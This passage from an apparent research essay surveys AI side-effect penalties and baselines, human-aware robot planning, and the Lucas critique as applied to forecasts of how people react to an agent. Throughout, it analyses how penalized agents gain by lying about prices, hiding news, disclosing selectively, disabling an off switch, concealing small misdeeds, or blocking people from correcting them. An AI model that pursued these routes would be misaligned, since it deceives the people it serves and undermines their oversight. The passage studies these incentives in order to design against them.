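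A simpler measure is based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline, and it did not cause interference. But the agent could never return to the starting state in this world, so the penalty was always at its maximum and had no influence on the agent. The same would happen with a person who could never return to their old opinion.

A later paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), formally defines interference. A penalty creates an interference incentive if, with the task reward removed and only the penalty left, some policy scores higher than the default policy, such as doing nothing. By this test, a penalty on an owner's total alarm creates this incentive whenever the assistant can block bad news from other sources. So does a penalty on a recommender for any drift in its users' tastes since they signed up.

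### Inaction: restored ignorance

With the inaction baseline, an assistant that has done nothing for the owner no longer has a reason to hide newspaper stories, because the owner would have read them anyway. In the example, hiding the stories alone now scores −5. But after the assistant has switched suppliers, it gains from bringing the owner back to 5, and its best plan is to lie about the price. This is offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own useful work so that the world matches the baseline again.

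Krakovna and colleagues tested for offsetting with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. With the inaction baseline and several of the distance measures, the agent took the vase off, collected the points and put it back on the belt to break. The vase would have broken without the agent, so every step with an intact vase added to the penalty.

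Some penalties avoided this by counting only losses the agent could not reverse. The agent could always put the vase back, so taking it off incurred no penalty and left nothing to offset. But people cannot easily unlearn what they have found out. A penalty on irreversible changes would therefore count the owner's discovery of the price, and the assistant would gain from preventing that discovery.

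Filan's version of the pink-car problem has this structure. Once a system has painted the car, the owner would normally post about it online, which would change many people's minds in ways that are hard to reverse. Filan expects that any penalty for differences from the world without the system would lead the system to trick the owner into not noticing the paint. Yudkowsky describes another case, in which an AI's answer leads a researcher to break up with a partner and the AI then does everything it can to reunite them.

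The default may involve a false belief. Victoria Krakovna, writing as Vika (2020), stresses in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* that a baseline describes what happens by default, which need not be what should happen. If the owner was about to fall for a scam, the inaction baseline includes the owner's false belief. An assistant that warns the owner is penalized for moving the owner's beliefs away from that baseline, even though the warning helps.

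Chance also makes it hard to measure changes from the inaction baseline. Krakovna and colleagues proved in 2020 that their type of penalty creates no interference incentive with this baseline if the environment has no randomness. But suppose a person who enters a room has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere if the person would knock it over, and it should not break the vase itself if the person would leave it standing. This requires comparing the agent's effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion. A simulation can do this by reusing the same random numbers, but Krakovna and colleagues don't know how to do it outside simulations. Likewise, nobody can check whether a particular owner would have been among the one in ten who change their vote without any help.

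### Stepwise inaction: slow persuasion

The stepwise baseline avoids offsetting because each action is penalized only once, when the agent takes it. Putting the vase back on the belt would be a new change and would add to the penalty. In the 2018 experiments, every penalty with this baseline produced the desired behavior in both the sushi and the vase worlds.

The penalty can miss slow effects, however. When an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact at the first comparison. When it later breaks, it would have broken even if the agent had skipped its latest action, so the baseline also includes the broken vase. The assistant could similarly influence its owner by signing them up for a weekly newsletter that lowers their rating by a tenth of a point per issue. The rating doesn't change on sign-up day, and every later issue arrives whatever the assistant does next. Within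 a year, the rating could fall by about five points without the assistant being penalized.

Designers usually deal with this by predicting two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and one in which it doesn't. In both, the agent does nothing afterwards. The newsletter's effect then appears as a difference between the two futures, and the assistant is penalized when it signs the owner up. Comparing the futures at a single date would miss later effects, so Krakovna and colleagues compared all future steps and gave distant ones less weight. This method works only if the agent can predict slow effects, and changes in opinion are much harder to predict than the movement of a vase on a conveyor belt.

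Even with perfect predictions, the agent has no reason to prevent the delayed effects of its earlier actions. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, an agent must open a door to go to the store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will break a vase. The penalty for the vase applies when the agent opens the door, because the vase would break if the agent did nothing more. After that, the baseline includes the broken vase, so closing the door would not reduce the agent's penalty.

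Suppose an assistant emails its owner that it has cancelled the home insurance, but hasn't yet added that a cheaper policy starts the same day. The assistant incurs a penalty for the alarm this first email causes. The owner now believes by default that the house is uninsured, and a second email would change that belief. If the penalty counts changes in both directions, the assistant incurs another penalty for correcting the false belief.

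Some offsetting is therefore desirable, including closing the door and sending the second email. For this reason, Krakovna and colleagues returned to the inaction baseline in 2020. They proposed relying on the task reward to prevent undesirable offsetting, for instance by rewarding the agent for as long as the vase stays intact instead of once for taking it off the belt.

In the electricity example, the designer could make 4 of the 6 points for switching depend on the owner still knowing the truth about the price. With the inaction baseline, lying about the price then scores 1 instead of 5. But the assistant's best plan is now to switch and hide the newspaper stories, which scores 4, compared with 3 for switching alone. The penalty counts only the owner's overall rating, so hiding the stories offsets the effect of the contract. To prevent this, the designer would have to penalize each influence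 on the rating separately, or also reward the assistant for letting the owner read the newspaper.

### Turner's trade-off

In 2018, the alignment researcher Alex Turner argued that an impact measure faces a dilemma whenever people react to what an agent does. Suppose an agent pushes a vase to one side, and a person then decides to break it. If the penalty counts the broken vase, the agent gains by preventing the person from breaking it. Turner calls such an agent clingy, meaning that it prevents other people's effects as well as its own. If the penalty ignores what people do, the agent can avoid it by manipulating or threatening people into causing the effects it wants.

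Opinions that spread through people's reactions raise the same problem. An owner who is pleased with the new electricity supplier might recommend it to the neighbors. If the penalty counts the neighbors' change of opinion, the assistant gains from keeping the owner quiet. If it doesn't, the assistant can convince the owner to pass on any opinion and incur no penalty for the neighbors who adopt it.

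Turner knew of no way to escape the dilemma without value judgments. An impact measure would have to distinguish someone who breaks a vase at gunpoint from someone who breaks it for their own reasons after the agent has acted.

Filan gives a test case for each side of the trade-off. In one, a supervisor gives a system one task a day, and one evening the system predicts that tomorrow's task will be to bring about a new ice age. It could manipulate the supervisor into asking it to set the table for lunch instead. In the other, a system can either make a tasty sandwich, which is nearly the best outcome by its objective, or talk people into building tiny robots that eat the world, which scores slightly higher.

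Filan says that all the published methods lead the agent to make the sandwich, but that their default versions also lead it to manipulate the supervisor. A reader objected that methods with a stepwise baseline should mostly pass the supervisor test. Filan defended the original claim but later withdrew the defense, so it is unclear how these methods would behave.

Krakovna doubted the first half of Turner's dilemma, arguing that holding people still is itself a large effect, so a penalty that counts human reactions might instead encourage the agent to avoid undue influence. Krakovna suggested a different trade-off, in which the stepwise baseline prevents offsetting but allows manipulation, while the inaction baseline does the reverse. Turner replied that it was hard to see how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong reason to offset.

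The electricity example supports Krakovna on what people would have done anyway and Turner on what they do in response to the agent. With the inaction baseline, hiding the stories scores −5 if the assistant does nothing else, so the assistant has no general reason to keep the owner's opinions fixed. But once it has switched suppliers, it gains from suppressing the owner's reaction, either by lying or by hiding the stories. Penalties on forecast reactions are mainly about responses to the agent, so they are more exposed to Turner's problem.

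An off-switch experiment by Krakovna and colleagues supports the same conclusion. The agent would be shut down before reaching its goal unless it disabled the switch. With the inaction baseline, the agent left the switch alone when the penalty was relative reachability or a similar measure that counted both gains and losses. Versions that counted only losses did not stop the agent from disabling it. A penalty can thus discourage an agent from blocking something that was going to happen anyway, depending on how the penalty measures distance.

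### Measuring abilities instead of effects

Later in 2018, Turner proposed attainable utility preservation as a way out of the dilemma. This method measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a range of other goals, without looking at effects on the world directly. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, write the penalty for taking action a in state s as

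(λ/n) Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here ∅ means doing nothing, n is the number of other goals, and λ plays the same role as μ. Q_i is the score the agent could get on goal i if it pursued that goal as well as possible after the action.

Suppose the household assistant's other goals are to pay bills early, build up savings and keep the house warm, and it could score 0.4 on each if it did nothing. Persuading the owner to hand over the bank passwords might raise all three scores to 0.9, so with λ at 1 the penalty would be 0.5. Persuading the owner to vote differently would probably leave all three at 0.4, so the penalty would be 0.

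Turner hoped that this would avoid both halves of the dilemma. The penalty does not depend directly on what people do, so the agent has little reason to stop them from acting. It also gains little from acting through them if that changes its own abilities as much as acting directly would. The method did well in small tests, including the sushi world. This was partly due to the stepwise baseline, since Krakovna and colleagues' version took the sushi away when it used the starting-state baseline.

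But the method can miss harm that makes no difference to the agent. In the comments on Vika's post, Turner conceded that the penalty would never register a broken vase on the other side of the planet. Turner saw the method mainly as a way to stop an AI from gaining catastrophic amounts of power, and expected a full solution to side effects to need more information about what matters to people. People's political opinions, for example, matter to them but may hardly affect what a household assistant can do.

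The method also gives the agent reasons to manage people's reactions. An agent can't achieve anything once people switch it off, so actions that make a shutdown more or less likely greatly change its abilities and bring a large penalty. Turner therefore expected the agent to avoid actions that people might disapprove of, but added that it would do small bad things, if any, only when almost sure that nobody would find out. Turner also listed concealment as one way an agent might get around the penalty.

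Turner's remedy was an additional penalty on any action that doesn't bring the agent closer to completing its task than doing nothing would. This would rule out the week of cheerful investment articles in the savings example, since the articles don't increase the owner's savings. But it works only if the designer divides the agent's behavior into small enough actions. If a single email both completes a transfer and soothes the owner, it counts as progress and avoids the additional penalty.

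A measure based on people's own abilities would cover more of what they care about. However, if it relies on their estimates of what they can achieve, the agent can manipulate those estimates. Turner gave the example of a person who is about to drive off a cliff and will realize it if they keep thinking. Realizing it would sharply lower their estimate of what they can achieve, so the agent benefits from distracting them.

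In 2022, Turner and colleagues worked out what problem this kind of penalty solves. In that problem, an agent starts out uncertain of its objective and later learns the true one from a human. They proved that the agent's best policy balances average reward across the possible objectives against the ability to pursue whichever one the human reveals.

The proof assumes that the human always reveals the true objective, at a random time that doesn't depend on the agent's actions. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that a real agent might prevent people from correcting it. The assumption also fails for the household assistant, because what it tells its owner affects whether and when the owner objects.

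## Can a penalty tell informing people from manipulating them?

A penalty on every change in belief also applies to helpful warnings, as in the earlier scam example. If the household assistant discovers that the boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, the assistant scores higher by staying silent, so a designer who wants warnings has to exempt honest information. Armstrong and Levinstein's exemption was too broad because it also covered misleading messages.

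One possible solution is to penalize only false beliefs. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alizadeh Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) studies changes in people's knowledge or beliefs that an AI system causes because nobody told it not to. It notes that a belief can become false without changing. If someone secretly eats the chocolate cake in the fridge, a housemate still expects to have it after dinner. Similarly, if an assistant secretly cancels the home insurance, the owner still believes the house is insured. A penalty on false beliefs catches such cases, which a penalty on changed beliefs would miss.

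But a true belief can do harm too. In another of their examples, Bob thinks the mall is closed and would happily go if it were open. His virtual assistant truthfully tells him that it is open, so he goes, but there is a pandemic and he gets infected. This is selective disclosure, which means telling someone a truth while leaving out others that would have changed their decision. Bob's assistant may have had no motive for the omission, but an agent that is penalized when people are alarmed does have one.

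### Matching an action to a statement

An exemption could compare what the assistant did with what a plain statement would have done. One proposal from alignment researchers makes this comparison using HCH, short for "humans consulting HCH". *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018) describes a man called Hugh who owns a machine that answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The chain can end if each copy answers easy questions directly and splits only the hard ones into parts. Paul Christiano, who wrote the piece, called HCH the best way available for now to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, but admitted it has plenty of problems.

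Under the proposal, an action a has very little influence on a person, apart from conveying a statement x, if over a range of questions q

HCH(q) | a ≈ HCH(x, q) | null

The left side is the answer the person's HCH would give after the agent takes action a. The right side is the answer it would give if the agent did nothing and x were attached to the question. A designer could use the average gap between the two sides as the penalty term R.

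Suppose x is "the boiler is leaking carbon monoxide" and q asks how much to spend on the boiler this week. With x attached to q, the owner's HCH answers $300, for a repair. A short note from the assistant leads to the same answer, so the assistant loses no points. If the assistant instead sets off every alarm in the house at 3 a.m., the owner might be so frightened that their HCH answers $9,000, for a new boiler. The assistant then loses points for the $8,700 difference.

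The proposal uses HCH instead of a simulation of the owner's next hour because HCH can in principle reflect long-term preferences, which matter most. But this also lets some manipulation through. Christiano guessed that ten levels of copies, each with a day to think and ten questions to ask, could start without calculus and get roughly as far as general relativity, though most people are less optimistic. A process that capable might see through a sales pitch that fools the real owner. The two sides of the condition would then match even though the pitch had fooled the owner into signing a contract.

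The condition also sets no standard for x, so a manipulative statement passes. The proposal aims only to limit manipulation to the kinds that work through text. One commenter asked where x comes from. If any x that fits will do, the agent may pull a gun to achieve whatever it could achieve by argument, provided the victim ends up in the same state. The designer could require x to be the literal content of the agent's message, which would rule out the gun but not a misleading message.

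Another objection is that an agent might barely change the answers to the questions and still greatly change what happens when people act on those answers. One suggested remedy is to include questions about whether the person approves of the AI's policy, because a designer who plans to ask HCH for guidance later needs those answers to be unmanipulated.

The condition compares only the final answers, so an agent could also satisfy it by manipulating people heavily, taking over their resources and then coercing them into answering in a "natural way". Suppose the owner's trust in the assistant rises from 3 to 9 while the assistant moves their savings, then falls back to 3 before anyone asks. The net change is 0, but the total movement is 12 points. A penalty on total movement would detect this, but it would also penalize a true storm warning followed by a true all-clear, unless the exemption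 applied to each message separately.

If an AI can predict HCH, it could ask HCH what to do, and the penalty would seem unnecessary. The hope behind the proposal is that an AI can more reliably tell that a plan affects HCH only by conveying certain information than it can work out HCH's answers. Nobody in the discussion offered a strong argument for this. HCH also may not have a single answer to predict. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that a "universal answer" could brainwash Hugh into returning the same answer, which would be consistent with HCH's definition. Christiano agreed that the definition can have several solutions and thought that ruling out a bad one would take work.

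### Robots that explain themselves

Researchers in human-aware planning have built working systems that weigh informing people against meeting their expectations. *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (Kambhampati, 2019) gives the example of a robot searching a damaged building while a human commander follows its progress on an old map. Debris blocks the path the commander expects the robot to take. The robot can clear the debris and use that path, or take another one and explain that the first is blocked. Clearing the debris conforms to the commander's picture of the task, while explaining changes that picture, a process called model reconciliation.

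Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024), in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, put both options into one objective. The robot picks a plan π and an explanation ε that minimize

αC(π) + βC(ε) + γI(π, M + ε)

C(π) is the cost of carrying out the plan, and C(ε) is the cost of giving and understanding the explanation. M is the person's model of the robot and its task, and M + ε is that model after the explanation. I measures how far the plan still departs from what would make sense to the person. This last term is a penalty on a predicted mental state, and γ plays the role of μ. The exemption for information is built in, because the robot computes I using M + ε rather than M.

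*Balancing Explicability and Explanations* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2017) tried a stricter version in which the plan must look like the best one to the person after the explanation. The robot minimizes the number of corrections it makes to the person's model plus w times the extra cost of its plan. In a mock rescue with 27 participants, the robot's own best plans cost 5.5 and needed 2.5 corrections on average. Plans that matched the person's expectations cost 16 and needed none, and compromise plans cost 8.5 and needed one. With these averages, the robot would conform if w were below about 0.13, compromise if w were between that and 0.5, and follow its own best plan and explain it if w were above 0.5.

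Even when the plan was the best one on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The researchers attribute this to the game's scoring, which made people cautious. The result also shows that a predicted reaction of zero can be wrong.

Conforming avoids the need to persuade anyone, but it leaves people's mistakes uncorrected. In one demonstration, a collapsed wall had opened a shortcut. With a low w, the robot cleared rubble from a less efficient route and mentioned only that the expected path was blocked, so the commander never heard about the shortcut.

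### True explanations and white lies

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) introduced the rule that every correction in these explanations must bring the person's model closer to the robot's own, so the robot can never assert something it believes is false. The robot can still leave things out. A minimally complete explanation, the shortest one that makes the robot's plan look best, may work only because the person holds other false beliefs.

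Their example is a Fetch robot, which has to tuck in its arm and crouch before it moves. A person who doesn't know this wonders why the robot's plan includes tucking the arm. The robot explains that it can't move with its arm out, and the plan makes sense. Later the person learns that the robot must also crouch. Both statements are true, but the second makes the plan confusing again, because the person doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the body and thinks a step is missing.

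A monotonic explanation avoids this problem because no further correction can stop the plan from looking best. For the Fetch robot, it consists of two facts, that moving requires crouching and that tucking the arm makes the robot crouch. Finding a monotonic explanation can take much longer. In four test problems about a planetary rover, it took 34 to 63 minutes, compared with less than two minutes for a minimally complete explanation. In another set of problems, the monotonic explanation was faster to find.

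If the designer drops the truth rule and keeps the objective, the robot gains from lying. The term I depends only on what the person believes after the explanation, so a false ε can reduce it as much as a true one. Suppose rubble blocks three passages and the robot must mention all three to justify a roundabout route. Falsely saying that one door is blocked would also justify the route. The truth adds 3β to the objective the robot minimizes and the lie adds β, so the robot lies for any β above zero.

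Sreedharan and colleagues observe that telling the truth may take a robot less computation than lying, because allowing lies gives it many more possible statements to search through. This seems a weak safeguard, since the robot can narrow the search by considering only lies that remove facts from the person's model. The truth rule is also hard to apply if the robot has no explicit model of the person and has only learned which explanations people like. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) warns that such explanations may satisfy users without being true.

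Some people don't object to lies of this kind. Chakraborti and Kambhampati (2018), in *Algorithms for the Greater Good!*, asked 147 online participants to imagine searching a building for victims after an earthquake. For 49 of them, the teammate was another human. Another 50 judged a robot's behavior towards its human teammate, and the remaining 48 had a robot as their teammate. On a five-point scale, participants rated whether it was fine to mislead the teammate in three situations:

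- **Belief shaping.** Saying that an area has already been searched, when it hasn't, so that the teammate goes where they are most useful.
- **White lie.** Saying that a door is blocked, because the true reasons for a route would take too long to explain.
- **Blocking a path.** Obstructing the teammate's way so that they have to unlock a door the other searcher needs, which makes the teammate's own route costlier.

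Participants then rated each act again on the assumption that the teammate would probably find out.

People split into two camps over belief shaping, and the split changed little with the type of teammate or the likelihood of discovery. White lies were more popular, with about 60% in favor when the teammate was a robot. When the teammate was likely to find out, white lies kept their support only if the teammate was a robot. Blocking the path also had about 60% support when done to a robot, but lost support when discovery was likely. Across all the questions, people judged a robot misleading a human almost exactly as they judged a human doing so.

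Participants also rated an explanation that was true but that the speaker had not used to plan the route, namely that two parts of the building don't connect. Only 15% opposed giving this explanation when the teammate was human. Many people seem willing to accept an explanation devised after the fact if it is accurate.

These answers are weak evidence of how people would treat a real assistant. The questions guaranteed that the deception would help the team, and participants knew about it, whereas a deceived owner would have no such guarantee and wouldn't know about the deception. Sreedharan and colleagues add that a robot with a faulty sensor may be wrong about what helps, and that a teammate may forgive an honest mistake much more easily than a lie that goes wrong.

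### A robot that closes the cupboard

Klassen and colleagues do without explanations and judge changes in belief by what happens to the person afterwards. In their setup, a robot finishes its task and a human then acts in the same kitchen. The robot receives its ordinary reward r at each step, multiplied by a weight α₁. At the last step it receives more:

r′ = α₁r + γα₂ E[V(h, s)]

Here s is the final state of the kitchen and h is everything the human has observed. V(h, s) is the total reward the human can expect from then on. It depends on both h and s because people act on what they have observed, but the results of their actions depend on the actual state. E is an average over what the human might want, γ discounts later rewards, and α₂ sets how much weight the robot gives the human's reward. In the experiments, α₁ and γ were 1, and α₂ was 4.01.

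The robot has to cook a meal and can see everything. The human can't see the robot's actions or look inside closed cupboards. Whoever takes an action loses 1 point. Cooking utensils start in the corner cupboard and dishes in the right-hand one. The researchers compared the augmented reward with the plain one, and with a version based on the false assumption that the human could see everything. The table gives the points the human lost because of the robot's actions.

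| Experiment | Human's situation | Augmented reward | Plain reward | Human assumed to see everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Needs the dishes, and checks the other cupboard if they are missing | 0 | −7 | 0 |
| B | Needs the utensils, and checks the other cupboard if they are missing | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| C | Needs the dishes, but checks only one cupboard | 0 | −∞ | 0 |
| D | Relies on a sign to know that the floor is wet | 0 | −10 | −10 |
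| E | Doesn't know about expired food in the right-hand cupboard | 0 | −8 | −8 |

In A, B and C, the robot with the augmented reward lost 4 points by putting everything back where the human expected it. The plain robot put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quicker. In C, the human then never found the dishes, which appears as minus infinity in the table. In D, the other two robots walked over the wet-floor sign and knocked it down, and the human slipped. The robot with the augmented reward took a detour and lost 2 points.

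In Experiment E, the robot has the same augmented reward but does something stranger. It closes the right-hand cupboard, which hides the food inside from the human. If the door stayed open, the human would see the food but not that it had expired. They would eat it, losing 3 points for time and 5 for getting sick. The robot loses 1 point by closing the door, but preventing the human's 8-point loss adds about 32 points to its reward.

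The human stays well by never learning that the food exists. The robot protected a true belief in D and prevented one in E, in both cases because the change in belief would hurt the human. The reward doesn't distinguish the two cases. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot directly penalize false beliefs, and that the robot avoids changing beliefs only to the extent that the change reduces the human's expected reward.

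The robot in the experiment had no way to speak, so closing the door was a reasonable choice. But suppose it could have told the human that the food had expired, losing 1 point as it did for closing the door, and that the human would have lost 1 point by listening. The human would have avoided the food either way. The robot would still have scored about 4 points more by closing the door, because the reward doesn't include what the human knows when they leave the kitchen. Closing the door would leave the human no safer than before if they opened the cupboard the next week.

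Klassen and colleagues also describe a cap that makes the starting state the baseline, so the robot earns nothing extra by making the human better off than at the start. The robot would still close the cupboard, since an open one leaves the human worse off. But it would gain nothing by warning a human who was going to find and eat the food anyway.

### Truthfulness, consent and endorsement

Selective disclosure is a hard case for any exemption because the agent can choose which true statements to make based on their effect on the penalty. In the savings example, the assistant scored 7 for lending out the owner's money after a week of cheerful articles and 5 for the safe account. Suppose the articles are all accurate, but they describe loans that paid well and leave out a recent jump in defaults.

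A truthfulness rule doesn't stop this. *Truthful AI* (2021) defines an honest system as one that avoids asserting anything it doesn't believe, and a truthful system as one that mostly avoids falsehoods. The assistant meets both standards and still scores 7. This is specification gaming, in which an AI satisfies the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* calls for a notion of manipulation that is robust to such gaming.

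*Truthful AI* also describes truthfulness amplification, in which the user asks the assistant whether its earlier statement was misleading or not fully true. If the assistant has to answer truthfully, it must admit that the articles left out the defaults. This improves on a ban on false sentences, and a designer could have the question asked automatically after every message. It still depends on the assistant soundly judging what counts as misleading, and on the follow-up answer not being selective too.

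Klenk's account in *Interpersonal Manipulation* covers true statements directly. Klenk argues that manipulators are negligent because they don't choose their method of influence for its potential to reveal reasons to the other person. On this account, the articles count as manipulation because the assistant chose them to reduce alarm. An assistant that picks messages by their effect on the penalty would be just as negligent when it happened to send a complete and balanced report. A designer who accepts Klenk's account would therefore have to change how the assistant chooses its words, because checking the words would not be enough.

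People often don't want to hear everything, and consent allows for that. An owner could agree in advance to let the assistant withhold minor worries. Chakraborti and Kambhampati discuss the same question in medicine, where some physicians once argued that patients should get only as much truth as is good for them. They ask what a patient is consenting to if the doctor withholds part of the truth. In *Chester v Afshar* (2004), a court found against a surgeon who had not mentioned a 1–2% risk of paralysis, without requiring the patient to prove that they would have refused the operation.

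By that standard, an owner who agrees to the loans without hearing about the defaults hasn't properly consented. But this is circular, because consent then requires adequate disclosure, which is what the designer was trying to define. Consent in advance avoids the circularity, but if the assistant decides which worries are minor, it loses fewer points by classifying more of them as minor.

Another test is later endorsement, meaning whether the person is glad of what the agent did once they know about it. This test handles several cases that truthfulness gets wrong. People usually forgive whoever hid a surprise party from them, and the human in experiment E would probably thank the robot, though they might have preferred it to throw the food away. Endorsement also fits the finding that support for white lies to humans fell when the teammate was likely to find out.

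However, people tend to judge a decision by how it turned out. Suppose the loans pay off nine times in ten and the owner objects only when they don't. Forecast disapproval is then 0.1, and at μ = 10 the assistant scores 9 − 1 = 8 for the selective articles, more than it scored when the penalty was on alarm. The assistant can also influence the owner's later judgment by choosing what the owner finds out about its conduct. Predicted endorsement is itself a predicted mental state, so it needs its own protection against belief-shaping.

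The monotonic explanations from robot planning come closer to dealing with selective disclosure. Applied to the owner's decision, they would require that no further truth could reverse what the message led the owner to decide. The articles fail this test because the owner would go back to the safe account on learning of the defaults. Telling Bob only that the mall is open fails too. In the kitchen, even saying nothing fails, because the human plans to go straight to the fridge but would change that plan if they learned only that the cupboard contained food. A warning that anything in that cupboard has expired would pass.

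Chakraborti and colleagues could compute such explanations because their robots worked from a finite list of facts and had an exact model of the person. They also assumed that people could work out the best plan as well as the robot could. There is no finite list of the facts relevant to someone's savings, and an assistant that mentioned every fact that might matter would write more than its owner would read. It would also have to predict how its owner reasons from each new fact, and owners may reason differently once they know how the assistant decides what to tell them.

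## What does the Lucas critique say about forecasts of human reactions?

Owners who learn how an assistant chooses its messages may start reacting to them differently. Economists call a general form of this problem the Lucas critique. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Robert Lucas argued that a statistical relation estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people's decision rules depend on the policy.

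Lucas was writing about large statistical models of national economies, which governments used to compare tax and monetary policies. Economists estimated how households and firms had behaved in the past, then simulated a new policy as if that behavior would continue. Lucas granted that the models forecast the next few quarters well. But forecasters kept them accurate by re-estimating them often, correcting them after recent errors, and ignoring data from before 1947. These practices would make little sense if the underlying relations were fixed.

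### The Phillips curve

The Phillips curve is a historical pattern in which high inflation coincides with low unemployment and high output. Most large macroeconomic models implied that a government could permanently lower unemployment by accepting permanently higher inflation. Lucas built a small model that produces the same pattern in the data, but in which permanently higher inflation does not permanently lower unemployment.

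Sellers in many separate markets see the price of their own goods but not the general price level. A seller wants to produce more when its own price rises relative to other prices, but not when all prices rise together. After an unexpectedly high price, the seller has to guess how much of the surprise is local. The best guess is the fraction

w = τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ² is the variance of local prices around the general level, and σ² is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If output rises by b percent for each percent of perceived local increase, averaging over all the markets gives

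y = wb(p − pᵉ) + trend

Here y is output, p is the general price level and pᵉ is the level people expected, all in logarithms, so differences are roughly percentages. Output departs from its trend only when prices surprise people. If people know that inflation averages π, they expect last year's prices plus π, and the equation becomes

y = wb(Δp − π) + trend

where Δp is actual inflation.

Suppose σ² and τ² are equal, b is 2 and inflation averages 2%. Then wb is 1, and output is 3% above trend in a year with 5% inflation. An economist with decades of such data would find that each extra point of inflation comes with an extra point of output, and wrongly forecast that permanent inflation of 5% will keep output 3% above trend. Once people expect 5%, output returns to trend. If the new policy also made inflation more erratic, so that σ² tripled, w would fall from 1/2 to 1/4, and surprise inflation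 would raise output by half as much as before.

The argument uses the economist John Muth's idea of rational expectations, the assumption that people's beliefs about the future match the true probabilities. But Lucas did not assume that people understand a new policy at once. If a government changes its policy without announcing any pattern, people find out gradually, and nobody can forecast how their behavior will change in the meantime.

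The errors can be large. An investment tax credit lets firms subtract part of the cost of new equipment from their taxes. Economists had estimated its effect as if every change in the credit were permanent, but firms that expect a credit to end soon have an extra reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that a credit lasting one year on average, with gaps averaging five years, would raise investment about 4.5 times as much as this standard method implied. He expected more realistic assumptions about delays to lower that figure somewhat. For a credit that is frequent but always short-lived, the factor was about 7.

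### Penalized agents and managed owners

The designer of a penalty can make the same mistake about an AI agent. Suppose the designer of the savings assistant chooses the weight μ using records from assistants that had no penalty. Those assistants never sent cheerful articles about investing, because doing so would only have lost them 1 point. In the records, owners' alarm averages 0.8 after risky loans and 0.1 in households where only the safe account was available. The designer calculates that any μ above about 5.7 will make the assistant choose the safe account, and sets it to 10. The assistant then sends the articles and lends out the money, because this earns 7 points and the safe account would earn 5.

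The records were accurate, but the penalty changed the assistant's decision rule. In the old households, alarm as low as 0.2 was a good sign that the savings were safe. Under the penalty, the same low alarm may mean that the assistant has prepared the owner for a risky loan.

The critique also applies to the forecast of the owner's reaction. Suppose the forecaster learned from people who came across cheerful articles by chance and took them as news about loans. Their alarm at a risky loan was only 0.2. Once an assistant sends such articles before every risky loan, owners may come to expect them. An invented rule of the same form as the output equation would be

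alarm = 0.8 − 0.6(c − cᵉ)

where c is 1 if the articles arrive and 0 if they don't, and cᵉ is what the owner expects. The first owners expect nothing, so the articles reduce their alarm to 0.2. Owners who fully expect the articles have an alarm of 0.8, as if nobody had sent them anything.

At first this error hurts only the owners. The penalty comes from the forecast, so while the forecaster still outputs 0.2, the assistant keeps its 7 points even though its owners are as alarmed as ever. Once the forecaster is retrained, the same plan scores 9 − 8 = 1, and the safe account becomes the better choice. Real owners might discount the articles only partly, and an assistant can still have a reason to send messages to people who see through them.

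### Failed forecasts without manipulation

The Lucas critique implies that forecasts will fail, but not that anyone will manipulate others. The sellers in Lucas's model don't deceive anyone, and neither do firms that buy equipment before a tax credit ends.

Forecasts can also fail because an agent behaves better. Suppose penalized assistants stop cancelling insurance policies without asking. Owners who used to check every email relax, and a forecaster trained on their earlier reactions now overestimates their alarm. We can't infer the direction of the error from the critique alone. In one of Lucas's examples, a government supplements people's income by a steadily growing amount, and the standard forecast of their extra spending can be too high or too low.

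Manipulation can succeed even when every forecast is correct. If each owner deals with the assistant only once, nobody learns to expect the articles, and alarm falls to 0.2 every time, as the forecaster predicts.

Whether an agent has an incentive to manipulate therefore still depends on the earlier comparison, in which the agent gains from shaping beliefs when μ times the fall in the forecast exceeds what it gives up to do so. The critique is relevant to how a designer estimates that fall and which plans the designer thinks to include. The penalty and the available plans create the incentive, but a designer who copies both the estimate and the list of plans from old records may overlook it.

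### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In Lucas's examples, a government changes its policy and old forecasts go wrong. A forecast can also change the behavior it predicts. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) give the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call such predictions performative.

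Let m be a predictive model and D(m) the data that people generate once someone puts m to use. The performative risk of m is its average error on the data it brings about:

PR(m) = E[ℓ(z; m)], with z drawn from D(m)

where ℓ is the loss, a measure of error. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that this model brings about, so retraining on those data would leave it unchanged.

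In one of their examples, with numbers filled in, a coin lands heads with probability 0.7 + 0.2m when the model forecasts 0.5 + m. If the model starts by forecasting 50%, the coin lands heads 70% of the time. Retraining raises the forecast to 70%, which raises the true chance to 74%. Further retraining raises the chance to 74.8% and then closer to 75%, where the forecast is exactly right and the model is stable.

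But the optimal forecast is about 83%, even though the coin then lands heads only about 77% of the time. The forecast is almost 7 percentage points too high, yet its average squared error is lower, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because it makes the coin more lopsided and therefore easier to predict. Similarly, a designer who trains an alarm forecaster to minimize its performative risk rewards the forecaster for making owners more predictable. The household would then contain two systems that benefit from influencing the owner.

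Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

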